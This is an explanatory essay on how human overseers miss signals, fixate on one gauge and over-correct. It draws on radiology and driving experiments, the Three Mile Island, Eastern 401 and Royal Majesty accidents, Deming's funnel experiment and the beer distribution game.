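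In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. A model that treats looking at something as noticing it would have counted the gorilla as noticed in those 12 cases.

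The radiologists were looking for small, pale, round spots, and they seem to have filtered out what did not match. Their training gave them limited protection. Four of them saw the gorilla, while none of 25 people without medical training did. As with head-up displays, a record of where a person looked does not prove that she noticed what was there. The result does not measure how often radiologists miss disease, because a gorilla has no medical meaning. Ignoring it neglects nothing that matters to the patient, so by Wickens's definition this is inattentional blindness without tunneling.

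#### Reading messages on the windscreen

de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested something closer to ordinary monitoring. Twenty-four drivers followed another car at 35 miles an hour on a closed test road while reading aloud text messages that a head-up display projected into their view of the road. They also had to call out three things whenever they saw them: the third brake light of the car ahead, a child-sized mannequin at the roadside, and a small grey wooden target. Each driver had 24 of these events, making 576 in total.

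The drivers missed 42 events (7%) and responded late to another 18. Of the 144 events in each condition, they missed or were late for 5 (about 3%) with no text to read, 14 (10%) with one line of text, 19 (13%) with two lines and 22 (15%) with three. The odds of detecting an event in time were 3.0 times as high without text as with one line, 4.5 times as high as with two lines and 5.4 times as high as with three.

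The evidence that reading any text made drivers miss more is much stronger than the evidence that the length of the text mattered. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard conclude that detection got worse as the text became longer. Misses did rise in that order, but none of the differences between text lengths was statistically significant. The odds of detection with three lines were 0.56 times those with one line (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with a large effect of length or with none.

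The type of event mattered too. Nobody missed the child mannequin completely, and most of the misses were of the brake light. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more misses at the edge of the drivers' vision. But the brake light stayed on for only about two seconds, while reading one message took from 2.4 seconds for one line to 7.3 for three. The mannequin and the wooden target stayed in place until the car had passed them. The mannequin was also much larger than the target, so its size may explain its advantage just as well as its importance does.

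Eye-tracking data existed for 38 of the 42 misses. In 33 of those 38, the driver's gaze had rested on the object for at least a tenth of a second, which the researchers classify as inattentional blindness. The similarity to the radiologists' result is uncertain because 29 of the 33 cases involved the brake light, which was in roughly the same line of sight as the text. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard acknowledge that the eye-tracker could not tell whether a driver was focusing on the display or on the road beyond it. Some drivers whom the study counts as having looked at the brake light may therefore have been reading the text in front of it. They still failed to notice a light they were facing, which is the practical danger of such a display, but this is less puzzling than looking at the light itself and not seeing it.

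The drivers also knew what to look for, whereas studies of inattentional blindness usually involve unexpected events, so even a 7% miss rate is notable.

### Measuring tunneling itself

Counting misses shows, at best, the result of tunneling. Some researchers have tried to create or detect tunneling itself so that they can study it more than once in the same person.

In their touchpad experiment, Begault and colleagues made one task more rewarding than another. They told participants that memorising the sequences and listening for their own call sign were equally important, but only the memory task had a running score and a chime for right and wrong answers. Participants missed more than a third of their call signs, although the voice was easy to hear and the call sign came up in one of every ten calls. Their performance on the memory task was not significantly worse than when they had no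 call signs to listen for. This suggests that they protected their performance on the scored task at the expense of listening for call signs.

This design gives each person about 200 chances to miss something, compared with one in a surprise experiment. But the comparison without call signs involved only six people, and one of its two results was close to showing a difference (p = 0.057). The researchers also assumed, without testing it, that people with nothing else to do would hear nearly every call sign. Results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one person. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning about control panels that give constant feedback on one measure and none on the others.

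Régis and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator–Automation Interactions*, tried to detect tunneling from eye movements and heart activity. They recorded both in an experiment designed to provoke tunneling in 23 people, then trained a classifier on the data from 18 of them. The rules it learned agreed with the research literature on tunneling, and it performed well on data from four people not used in training. Four people are enough to show that the idea is feasible but far too few to estimate the detector's error rate. A detector used at work would also have to distinguish tunneling from justified concentration, which can look the same from outside, as when an overseer stares at a boiler's water gauge because the water really is running low.

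A simpler approach is to check whether a person has looked at a particular change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, built a system that does this for people commanding drones. Twenty-five students, mostly with military training, used three drones to protect a simulated convoy. When a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a threatened area, the system checked whether the student looked at the relevant part of the display within three seconds. If not, it showed a message, a colour change or a flashing box. Each student completed one mission with the system and one without.

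Students scored higher with the system (p = 0.013) on a measure that combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. But only students who did the mission without the system first improved. Those who started with the system scored about the same both times (p = 0.77).

Practice could explain this pattern. Students who used the system on the second mission had both the system and practice on that mission, while those who used it on the first had the system on one mission and practice on the other. If the system and practice helped about equally, their effects on the difference between missions would add up in the first group and cancel out in the second. The result is therefore compatible with a real benefit about as large as that of one earlier mission, but also with a system that helps only people who already know the task.

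The evidence on attention is weaker. The researchers compared four eye measurements in each of four areas of the display and found significant differences in two of the 16 comparisons, both for the bar showing the convoy's health. Without the system, students' individual glances at the bar lasted longer (effect size r = 0.52) and their total time on it was longer (a median of 19 seconds against 13, r = 0.41). Chance alone would be expected to produce nearly one significant result in 16. Jei and colleagues point out that the convoy may have suffered more damage without the system, which would have given students more reason to check its health. The system did not significantly affect how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of them said they had not noticed the cues. The study did not measure how many changes the students missed, so it does not show whether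 the system reduced misses.

### How far the results generalise

The main difficulty in studying surprise is that it wears off. In the pooled simulator data, the effect was largest for events outside the cockpit, where the miss rate fell from 50% for a pilot's first off-nominal event to 23% for later ones. A pilot who has just met one aircraft on the runway starts to look for another. Experimenters can therefore collect only about one surprising event from each participant, so an experiment with 24 people yields about 24 data points. Even the radiologists' lopsided result, 20 misses in 24, is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 63% to 95%.

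Experimenters who repeat their events get more data, but the events stop being a surprise. The drivers on the test road had 24 events in a session of at most two hours, an average of at least one every five minutes. A real overseer might wait months or years for a serious fault. Since people miss events more often when they expect them less, studies with frequent events probably understate how often overseers miss rare ones.

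Other features of the experiments could make people look worse than they are at work. Many of the simulator studies used a single pilot, whereas an airliner has two. Iani and Wickens's pilots had an average age of 22 and 430 hours of flying experience, and some of the drivers had probably never used a head-up display. Researchers also have reason to choose events that people might miss, because an event everybody notices gives them nothing to compare.

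Miss rates also depend heavily on how long an event lasts. Wickens and colleagues planned to include real accidents in their analysis, but they found from the official reports that pilots had eventually noticed the problem in nearly all the relevant cases. They had to abandon miss rates for accidents, and the reports rarely showed when the pilot had first noticed. An experimenter can end a trial after a few seconds and record a miss, but a fault in a real aircraft continues until somebody deals with it. In practice, harm may therefore come more often from noticing a problem late than from never noticing it, and most of these experiments did not measure delay well enough to show how late people notice.

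The number of missed events depends on both the miss rate and how often the event happens. If a hazard arose on one flight in 10,000 and pilots missed it 32% of the time, they would miss it about once in 31,000 flights. That may be tolerable for a hazard that a second pilot or an alarm would usually catch, but unacceptable for one that would destroy the aircraft.

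## What part did fixation play in major accidents?

People have misread automated systems for far longer in accidents than they could in an experiment. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 didn't notice the plane's slow descent until seconds before it crashed. In 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island missed an open valve for more than two hours. In 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty navigated for more than 33 hours without noticing that their satellite receiver had lost its signal. All three crews neglected important signals, but only the Three Mile Island operators also over-corrected.

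### Three Mile Island (1979)

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, used water under high pressure to carry heat away from its core. The pressure kept the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the rest of the cooling system, held water with steam above it. In normal operation this was the only steam in the system, so the water level in the pressurizer showed how full the whole system was. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself.

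Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water could no longer shed its heat properly, so it warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped the reactor shut itself down. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

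Water and steam kept escaping, and the pressure kept falling. Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned in training never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water. A solid system has no steam cushion, which makes its pressure hard to control and can damage it. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought the injection was "excessive" because the level was rising. The crew then began draining water from the system.

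#### Why the water level misled them

At first the level rose because more water was going in than leaking out. The operators were therefore roughly right that the system was filling, although the falling pressure should already have made them suspect a leak. About a minute after Frederick cut the flow, the level stopped being a reliable guide. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, and the pressure had fallen so far that water began to boil inside the reactor.

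Ignoring changes in the density of the water, the relationship is:

water in the pressurizer = all water in the system − capacity of the rest of the system + steam in the rest of the system

With no steam outside the pressurizer, the last term is zero, and the pressurizer loses a gallon for every gallon the system loses, so its level falls. But suppose the system loses 5,000 gallons while steam bubbles with a volume of 7,000 gallons form in the reactor and pipes. The steam pushes water into the pressurizer, which gains 2,000 gallons, so its level rises even though the system has less water.

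The control panel at Three Mile Island showed the pressure and temperature of the water, but no instrument showed directly that the water was turning to steam. The operators had to work that out by combining the two readings. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), made this point in its criticism of the control room.

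Any cut to the injection would have been risky while the system was leaking, and the operators cut it by more than 90%. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. That loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, over three times the flow Frederick had left running. The comparison is rough because the total includes water the crew drained on purpose.

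By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on people's physical health.

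#### The signals they discounted

Several other signals pointed to a leak or to boiling:

| Time | Signal | What it meant | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Falling pressure with a steady water temperature | The system was losing water | Acted on the pressurizer level instead |
| First two hours | High temperature in the pipe below the relief valve | The valve was open | Attributed it to leftover heat and an existing small leak |
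| 4:11 | High water in the sump of the reactor building | A leak or break | Turned off the sump pumps, not knowing where the water came from |
| 4:20 | High neutron count in the core | Steam in the core | Did not recognise its meaning |
| Shortly after 5:00 | Severe shaking of the main coolant pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Shut the pumps down to protect them |

The pipe temperature was the most direct clue that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of around 200°F when nothing serious was wrong. He recalled a reading of about 230°F on the morning of the accident, while the recorded data reached 285°F. He reasoned that the valve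 had just opened and the pipe needed time to cool. This was sensible for the first few minutes but became less plausible as the pipe stayed hot.

#### How well does fixation fit?

Of the three patterns of fixation, "this and nothing else" fits best. The operators held on to one goal, avoiding a solid system, and kept limiting the injection and draining water to achieve it. Zewe's explanation of the hot pipe is closer to "everything is O.K."

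However, the operators' attention seems to have been scattered at least as much as it was narrow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Eight minutes in, the operators found that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and opened the valves. They also checked the sump level on the computer and dealt with the shaking pumps.

The operators had also noticed the central contradiction but did not know how to interpret it. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. The operators said they had never encountered this combination of events, either at the plant or in training.

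The evidence is mixed on whether newcomers solved the problem fairly quickly, as one would expect if fixation were the main problem. Somebody closed the backup valve at 6:22 and stopped the leak, possibly after a question from the reactor manufacturer's representative during a telephone call or a suggestion from a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Frederick testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. Kunder had been there for more than an hour and a half by then, and nobody restored the high-pressure injection for almost another hour after the leak stopped.

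A similar event at another plant is the best evidence that one crew's fixation was not the only cause. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there interfered with the injection too. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so nothing serious happened. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. According to the President's Commission, neither the company nor the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), passed clear instructions on to other plants before the accident. Two crews made the same mistake in the same circumstances, which suggests that they had learned the same wrong lesson about the gauge.

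#### What the investigators blamed

The NRC's investigators found in NUREG-0600 that the operators had paid "undue attention" to avoiding a solid system. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it saw the more fundamental causes as deficient training, confusing procedures, the failure to learn from earlier incidents and a poorly designed control room. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer ran more than two hours behind.

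The two findings are compatible, since the training and procedures explain why the operators paid so much attention to the level. But "undue" is a questionable word for this attention, because the written emergency procedure told operators to control the pressurizer level. *NUREG-0600, Investigation into the March 28, 1979 Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about the report of the same name, calls that procedure unacceptable for any leak at the top of the pressurizer, where this leak was. The committee also complained that the investigators' narrow remit tended to produce a "catalog of violations" with little recognition of what had led the operators into error.

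Most later opinion agreed with the committee. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that most blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. A post on the nuclear-power blog Atomic Insights, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, goes further and argues that the operators made errors only once the plant was outside the conditions its designers had understood. This argument is convincing for the first few minutes but less so for the next two hours, when the pipe stayed hot and water collected in the sump.

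The President's Commission also found something like fixation among the regulators. The NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe and paid too little attention to small leaks, which were much more likely. The commission also said that the industry treated complying with regulations as the same thing as being safe, which is a form of metric fixation.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 (1972)

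On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and put the aircraft on autopilot while they investigated. The first officer took out the light assembly and could not get it back in properly. The captain sent the flight engineer below the cockpit to look at the wheel directly, so all three crew members were now working on the same problem.

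The autopilot then stopped holding the altitude, probably because one of the pilots had nudged the control column. The aircraft began a descent too gentle to feel. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft had lost 250 feet, but neither pilot mentioned it. An air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked the crew how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude. They replied that they were ready to turn back towards the airport. The first officer noticed that something was wrong with the altitude seconds before the crash, too late to recover. About 100 of the 176 people on board died. The nose wheel had been down the whole time, and the bulbs in the light had burned out.

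In its 1973 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, said the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. It said their preoccupation with the nose-wheel light had distracted them.

This is a good example of attentional tunneling, because the crew spent four minutes on a problem that could have waited, while nobody watched the altitude. It is a weaker example of fixation. "This and nothing else" fits the repeated work on the light, but the crew were not holding to a wrong diagnosis of it. Their serious mistake was believing they were still at 2,000 feet, and the first officer began to question that as soon as he noticed the altitude. The chime could have prompted them to revise that belief earlier, but the pilots may never have noticed it.

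The crew neglected the descent and did nothing about it until the last moment, so there was no over-correction either. They also had some reason to think nobody needed to watch the altitude, because they had left it to the autopilot. In this respect the accident is as much an example of trust in automation as of fixation on an unlit bulb.

### The Royal Majesty (1995)

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for sideways drift. It chirped for a second, and nobody had connected an external alarm. From then on, it displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite position).

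The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

#### Checks that shared a source

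The officers appeared to have several ways of checking the ship's position. A map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned route. An officer plotted the position on a paper chart every hour, and an alarm would sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres.

The map used the GPS data, and the officers took their hourly positions from the same receiver. The autopilot estimated its position from the same speed and heading instruments that the GPS was now using, so its estimate matched the GPS position almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The agreement among these three checks therefore gave hardly more evidence than a single check would have.

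The ship had an independent radio-navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found their positions about a mile apart. The NTSB did not accept that the officers had been cross-checking properly, because anyone who compared the two regularly should have seen the discrepancy.

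#### The last four hours

At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy that marked the start of the shipping lanes to Boston. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the correct buoy.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. A lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but twice told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and was on track, and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Shortly after 10:10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the second officer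 took no action. About ten minutes later the ship swerved unexpectedly, and he switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge and ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship hit the bottom before the helmsman could respond.

The depth alarm gave no warning because the crew had left it at its harbour setting of zero. According to the NTSB, the usual setting of three metres might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

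#### How well does fixation fit here?

The second officer's behaviour fits the "everything is O.K." pattern, at least for the missing buoy, which he attributed to the radar. His interpretation of the red lights and the discoloured water is less clear, because he may not have explained them to himself at all. His false reports to the captain also complicate the diagnosis, because they suggest he knew the missing buoy mattered, or at least that the captain would think so.

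The other officers fit the pattern less well. The chief officer had found a buoy at about the expected time and place, so he had some evidence for his belief, although he should have tried harder to confirm it. The captain asked about the buoys repeatedly and received false answers.

The NTSB suggested that the map misled the officers because it was so salient and looked so accurate, and said they were in effect "sailing the map display". This may explain why the second officer trusted the map over the lookouts, but not why nobody noticed the letters on the GPS receiver, since the officers were reading their hourly positions from it. Over more than 33 hours, they should have looked at its small screen more than 30 times. All of them later said they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them.

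Complacency and automation bias seem to explain this better than tunneling. The weather was good, and the officers had no urgent task. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and they had come to rely on the alarm to tell them when it failed. The NTSB compared this to the 1987 Detroit crash, in which the pilots seem to have relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps themselves. As on Flight 401, nobody over-corrected, because they didn't think a correction was needed.

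### Is "fixation" an explanation or only a label?

Some researchers doubt that terms like these explain accidents. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised "complacency" in particular. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence could refute such explanations, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

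The same criticism applies to careless uses of "fixation". Suppose an investigator says that the Three Mile Island operators cut the injection because they were fixated on the water level. If the only evidence for the fixation is that they cut the injection, the explanation is circular. It also depends on hindsight, because the investigator might have praised the same behaviour as concentration if the water level had been the right signal.

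In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that many experiments support the three concepts in their title. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish it from performance. If so, an experimenter can find that someone has lost track of a situation even when nothing goes wrong, and explaining an accident by that loss is no longer circular.

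This reply does not automatically apply to fixation, which was not one of the three concepts. Some experiments of the same kind support tunneling, but showing that it occurs in a simulator does not show that it caused a particular accident. Nobody recorded where the operators at Three Mile Island were looking, and investigators had to reconstruct their reasoning from testimony and plant records.

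The critics are most persuasive about Three Mile Island. The gauge, the training and Davis-Besse together explain why the operators cut the flow, and made that mistake predictable. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer and an NRC official had both warned that operators might make this kind of mistake. Calling the operators fixated adds little to that explanation. It does draw attention to a separate question: why they kept the same view for two hours as contrary signs accumulated. Poor understanding could explain much of that too, and calling it fixation doesn't help determine how much.

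The reply is stronger for Flight 401. The cockpit recording showed that the crew were preoccupied with the light, so the evidence for this does not depend on knowing that the aircraft crashed. Having somebody watch the altitude was also a basic rule of flying well before this accident.

The Royal Majesty is an intermediate case. Some of what the officers did clearly violated standards that existed before the accident, so the criticism of the second officer is not merely hindsight. Good seamanship required more than one source of position, and the captain's standing orders required a report of any missing buoy. But these violations do not show what the officers were thinking. The NTSB was suitably cautious and wrote only that the convincing map "may" explain why they did not realise they were off course.

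These accidents do not show how dangerous it is in general to concentrate on one signal, because investigators rarely write long reports about crews who did so and were right, or who were wrong but noticed in time. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often crews concentrate in this way without having an accident, and accident reports do not contain that figure.

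## Why does steering by one signal lead to over-correction?

An overseer can over-correct even when she reads her signal accurately and only wants to return the system to its target. The reading may be off target by chance (noise), or her last correction may not have taken effect yet (delay). Other signals may provide better evidence about the same quantity (lost information), and the control she uses may disturb something she isn't watching (side effects).

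Lost information and side effects come directly from watching one signal. Noise and delay can also mislead an overseer who watches every dial, but she is more likely to notice that a high reading was a fluke or that her last correction is already working.

The harm depends heavily on the gain, which is the fraction of an observed error that a controller tries to remove in one adjustment. If the boiler reads 10 degrees too hot and the overseer turns the fuel down enough to cool it by 5 degrees, her gain is 0.5.

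### Noise: correcting errors that were only chance

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming devised the funnel experiment to show how adjusting a process can make it worse. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close to a target as possible. The marbles scatter even if the funnel never moves. Deming compared four rules for moving the funnel between drops, and *The Funnel Experiment*, a set of teaching notes, reproduces his results for 15 drops. The random scatter was the same under each rule, so only the adjustments differed. In this table, V is the variance of the scatter, or its average squared size.

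| Rule | Where the funnel goes after each drop | Average squared miss in 15 drops | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays over the target | 7.6 | V |
| 2 | From its current position, it moves by the size of the last miss in the opposite direction | 20.7 | 2V |
| 3 | It moves to the opposite side of the target, as far away as the last miss | 84.7 | Grows by V with every drop |
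| 4 | It moves to where the last marble stopped | 17.8 | Grows by V with every drop |

Rule 2 is probably the closest to what a conscientious overseer would do. If the marble stops 3 units to the left, she moves the funnel 3 units to the right. But the scatter that caused the miss was a one-off, so the next marble misses by its own scatter plus the 3 units she added. Each result now contains two random errors instead of one, which doubles the variance in the long run. (It rose by a factor of 2.7 in Deming's 15 drops, which are too few for the ratio to settle down.)

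Rule 2 has a gain of 1. For any other gain K, suppose the setting is off by some amount and the overseer removes a fraction K of each error she observes. Because the observed error is the offset plus fresh noise:

next offset = (1 − K) × current offset − K × noise

In the long run the variance of the offset settles at a value U, which satisfies:

U = (1 − K)²U + K²V, so U = KV ÷ (2 − K)

The output contains both the offset and the next piece of noise, so:

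output variance = U + V = 2V ÷ (2 − K)

A gain of 0.2 gives a variance of 1.11V, so cautious correction does little harm. A gain of 1 gives 2V, a gain of 1.5 gives 4V and a gain of 1.9 gives 20V. The variance grows without limit as the gain approaches 2. Hardt and Siu, in *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control*, give the same formula and conclude that it is best to leave a process like this alone.

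People make such processes worse in practice. In Shraim's (2018) *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, student volunteers launched balls from a catapult, first without adjusting it and then while adjusting it to try to hit a target 80 inches away. The spread between the upper and lower limits Shraim calculated for the launches rose from 11.1 inches to 28.1. But the average got slightly closer to the target, going from about 2 inches too far to about 1 inch too short.

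The size of the increase is hard to interpret. Shraim calculated the limits from the differences between consecutive launches, which exaggerates the spread if over-correction makes the launches alternate between long and short. The students could also change several settings, such as the stretch of the rubber band, and may not have known how far each change would move the ball.

In the MIT lecture *Cycle to Cycle Control*, Hardt tells a story about a large mineral-processing plant where the operators constantly adjusted the settings. A researcher arranged with the managers to secretly disconnect the controls. The operators kept making adjustments, which now had no effect, and the plant's variance fell. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, and Hardt calls this kind of evidence circumstantial.

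#### When disturbances persist

MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that active control increases variance in some situations, but that these are uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used it with excellent results for decades. Active control can reduce variance when one error helps to predict the next. For example, a refinery that receives a heavy batch of crude oil may be processing it for hours, whereas the landing point of one marble in the funnel experiment has no effect on the next drop.

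A simple model gives the exact condition. Let r be the correlation between one disturbance and the next, and suppose it fades by the same factor at every further step. If V is now the variance of the disturbances:

output variance = 2V(1 − r) ÷ [(2 − K)(1 − r + rK)]

With r = 0 this becomes the earlier formula. Correction reduces the variance only if K is less than 3 − 1/r. If r is one third or less, no amount of correction reduces it. If r is 0.5, any gain below 1 reduces the variance, and full correction (K = 1) leaves it unchanged. If r is 0.8, full correction cuts the variance by 60%, to 0.4V. Hardt and Siu simulated disturbances with this correlation and reported a slightly smaller reduction of up to 50%.

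Hardt and Siu also tested both cases on real machines. In a simple bending process, the disturbances were independent, as with the marbles. In injection moulding, they were correlated. Hardt explains in his lecture that a large metal mould takes several cycles to reach a new temperature. The results closely followed the predictions.

Deming's claim that adjusting a stable process to make up for a bad result always makes the output worse is too strong. It holds if each error is independent of the last one. But by "stable" he meant that the results stay within predictable limits, and a process with r = 0.8 can do that too. He and MacGregor still disagree less than they appear to, because his warning was about stable processes.

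An overseer can't tell from one reading whether an error is momentary or persistent. A boiler that reads 10 degrees too hot could have had a brief fluctuation, which she should ignore, or a fuel valve that has slipped open, which she should correct in full. Earlier readings or a second signal would help her decide. If she reacts to the flashing temperature before looking at either, she is treating every error as persistent.

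### Delay: correcting the same error twice

Correcting the whole error works perfectly when there is no noise and no extra delay. Hardt simulated a process in which each correction took effect by the next reading. A gain of 1, which corrects the whole error, removed a fixed error in one cycle, while a gain of 0.5 took about eight. A gain of 1.5 also took about eight, but the process swung back and forth before it settled. With a gain of 2, it never settled.

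Now suppose that each correction to the boiler takes one step longer to work. The overseer still corrects the whole error she sees:

| Step | Error she sees | Correction she orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 1 | +10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | +10 |
| 4 | −10 | +10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +10 | −10 |

At step 1 her first correction hasn't taken effect, so she orders the same correction again. The first one brings the boiler to its target at step 2, and the second pushes it 10 degrees too low at step 3. By step 6 the boiler is back at its starting temperature. The cycle repeats every six steps indefinitely, even though her corrections are the only disturbance.

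The equation for this process is:

next error = current error − K × previous error

With no extra delay, the swings die out only if the gain is below 2. That limit falls to 1 with one extra step of delay, about 0.62 with two, and about 0.45 with three. A gain that works well on a fast system can therefore make a slower one swing out of control.

She can avoid the swings without lowering her gain if she keeps track of what she has already ordered. At step 1 she would see an error of +10, remember that she had already ordered a change of −10, and do nothing. The boiler would reach its target at step 2 and stay there. To do this, she has to pay attention to her pending orders, which the temperature gauge doesn't show.

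#### Cold storage and beer

Reichert and Dörner (1988) had people control the temperature of a simulated refrigerated warehouse by hand. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, a short German report, describe the system as simple because it had one control and one temperature to bring to a target. However, the feedback was delayed, and the temperature changed over time in a non-linear way even if nobody touched the control. People did badly. The non-linear changes may have caused some of the difficulty, but side effects and a flood of alarms cannot explain it, because there was only one control and one target.

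The best-known experiment of this kind is the "beer distribution game", a simulated supply chain that MIT developed for teaching. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper published as a journal article in 1989, Sterman analysed how people played it. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week and each case of unfilled orders costs a dollar. The players can't discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

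Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. This increase is the only outside disturbance in the game, yet the players' orders and stocks swung widely, with an average period of 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so a rise of 4 cases had grown into a rise of 28. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used no more information than the players had.

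Sterman collected records from 48 games with 192 players, but he analysed only 11 games because the others had too many errors in their handwritten records. Records of the games with the largest swings tended to have slightly more errors, so the 44 players he kept were probably a little better than average.

To find out what the players were doing wrong, he fitted a rule to each player's orders:

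orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α acts as the gain, and β is the fraction of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The rule explained 71% of the variance in players' orders on average. The best values for both α and β were 1, but the average β was only 0.34, as if players had ignored roughly two thirds of the beer on order. Only five of the 44 players had a β above two thirds.

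Sterman illustrates the mistake with someone in a restaurant who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because she is still hungry. One factory player did much the same, ignoring the beer already on order (β = 0) and ordering about two thirds of the shortage (α = 0.65) every week for three weeks before any of it arrived. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69. Another factory player, who took all the beer on order into account and had an α of 0.35, received even more extreme orders from the distributor, but this player's own orders swung less than the distributor's.

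The players gave less weight to the beer on order even though they had a written record of every order they placed. Sterman suggests this was partly because the beer on order was less salient than the stock on hand and didn't directly add to their costs. This fits the idea of steering by one signal well, although he inferred the weights from the players' orders and did not observe where they looked.

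#### How well does the beer game generalise?

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players the range of likely demand and removed the usual operational reasons for ordering too much. Players' orders still varied more than the demand they faced, which suggests that their extra ordering wasn't just a prudent response to not knowing what customers would do.

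Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the game improved significantly with repeated practice, so practice may help more than Sterman expected. He thought experience might teach players little, because most of them blamed their results on the customers. When he asked them after the game to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing, and some refused to believe the real figures. A player who blames the customers will ask for better forecasts instead of changing how he or she orders. An overseer who faces a serious fault once in several years will not get repeated practice on the job.

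Sterman also doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. He thought a more likely problem was that each firm doesn't know what its competitors have on order. The situation of an overseer with a single system is more like the players', but she could face the firms' problem if a colleague or an automatic controller is correcting the same error without her knowledge.

### Lost information: trusting the poorer gauge

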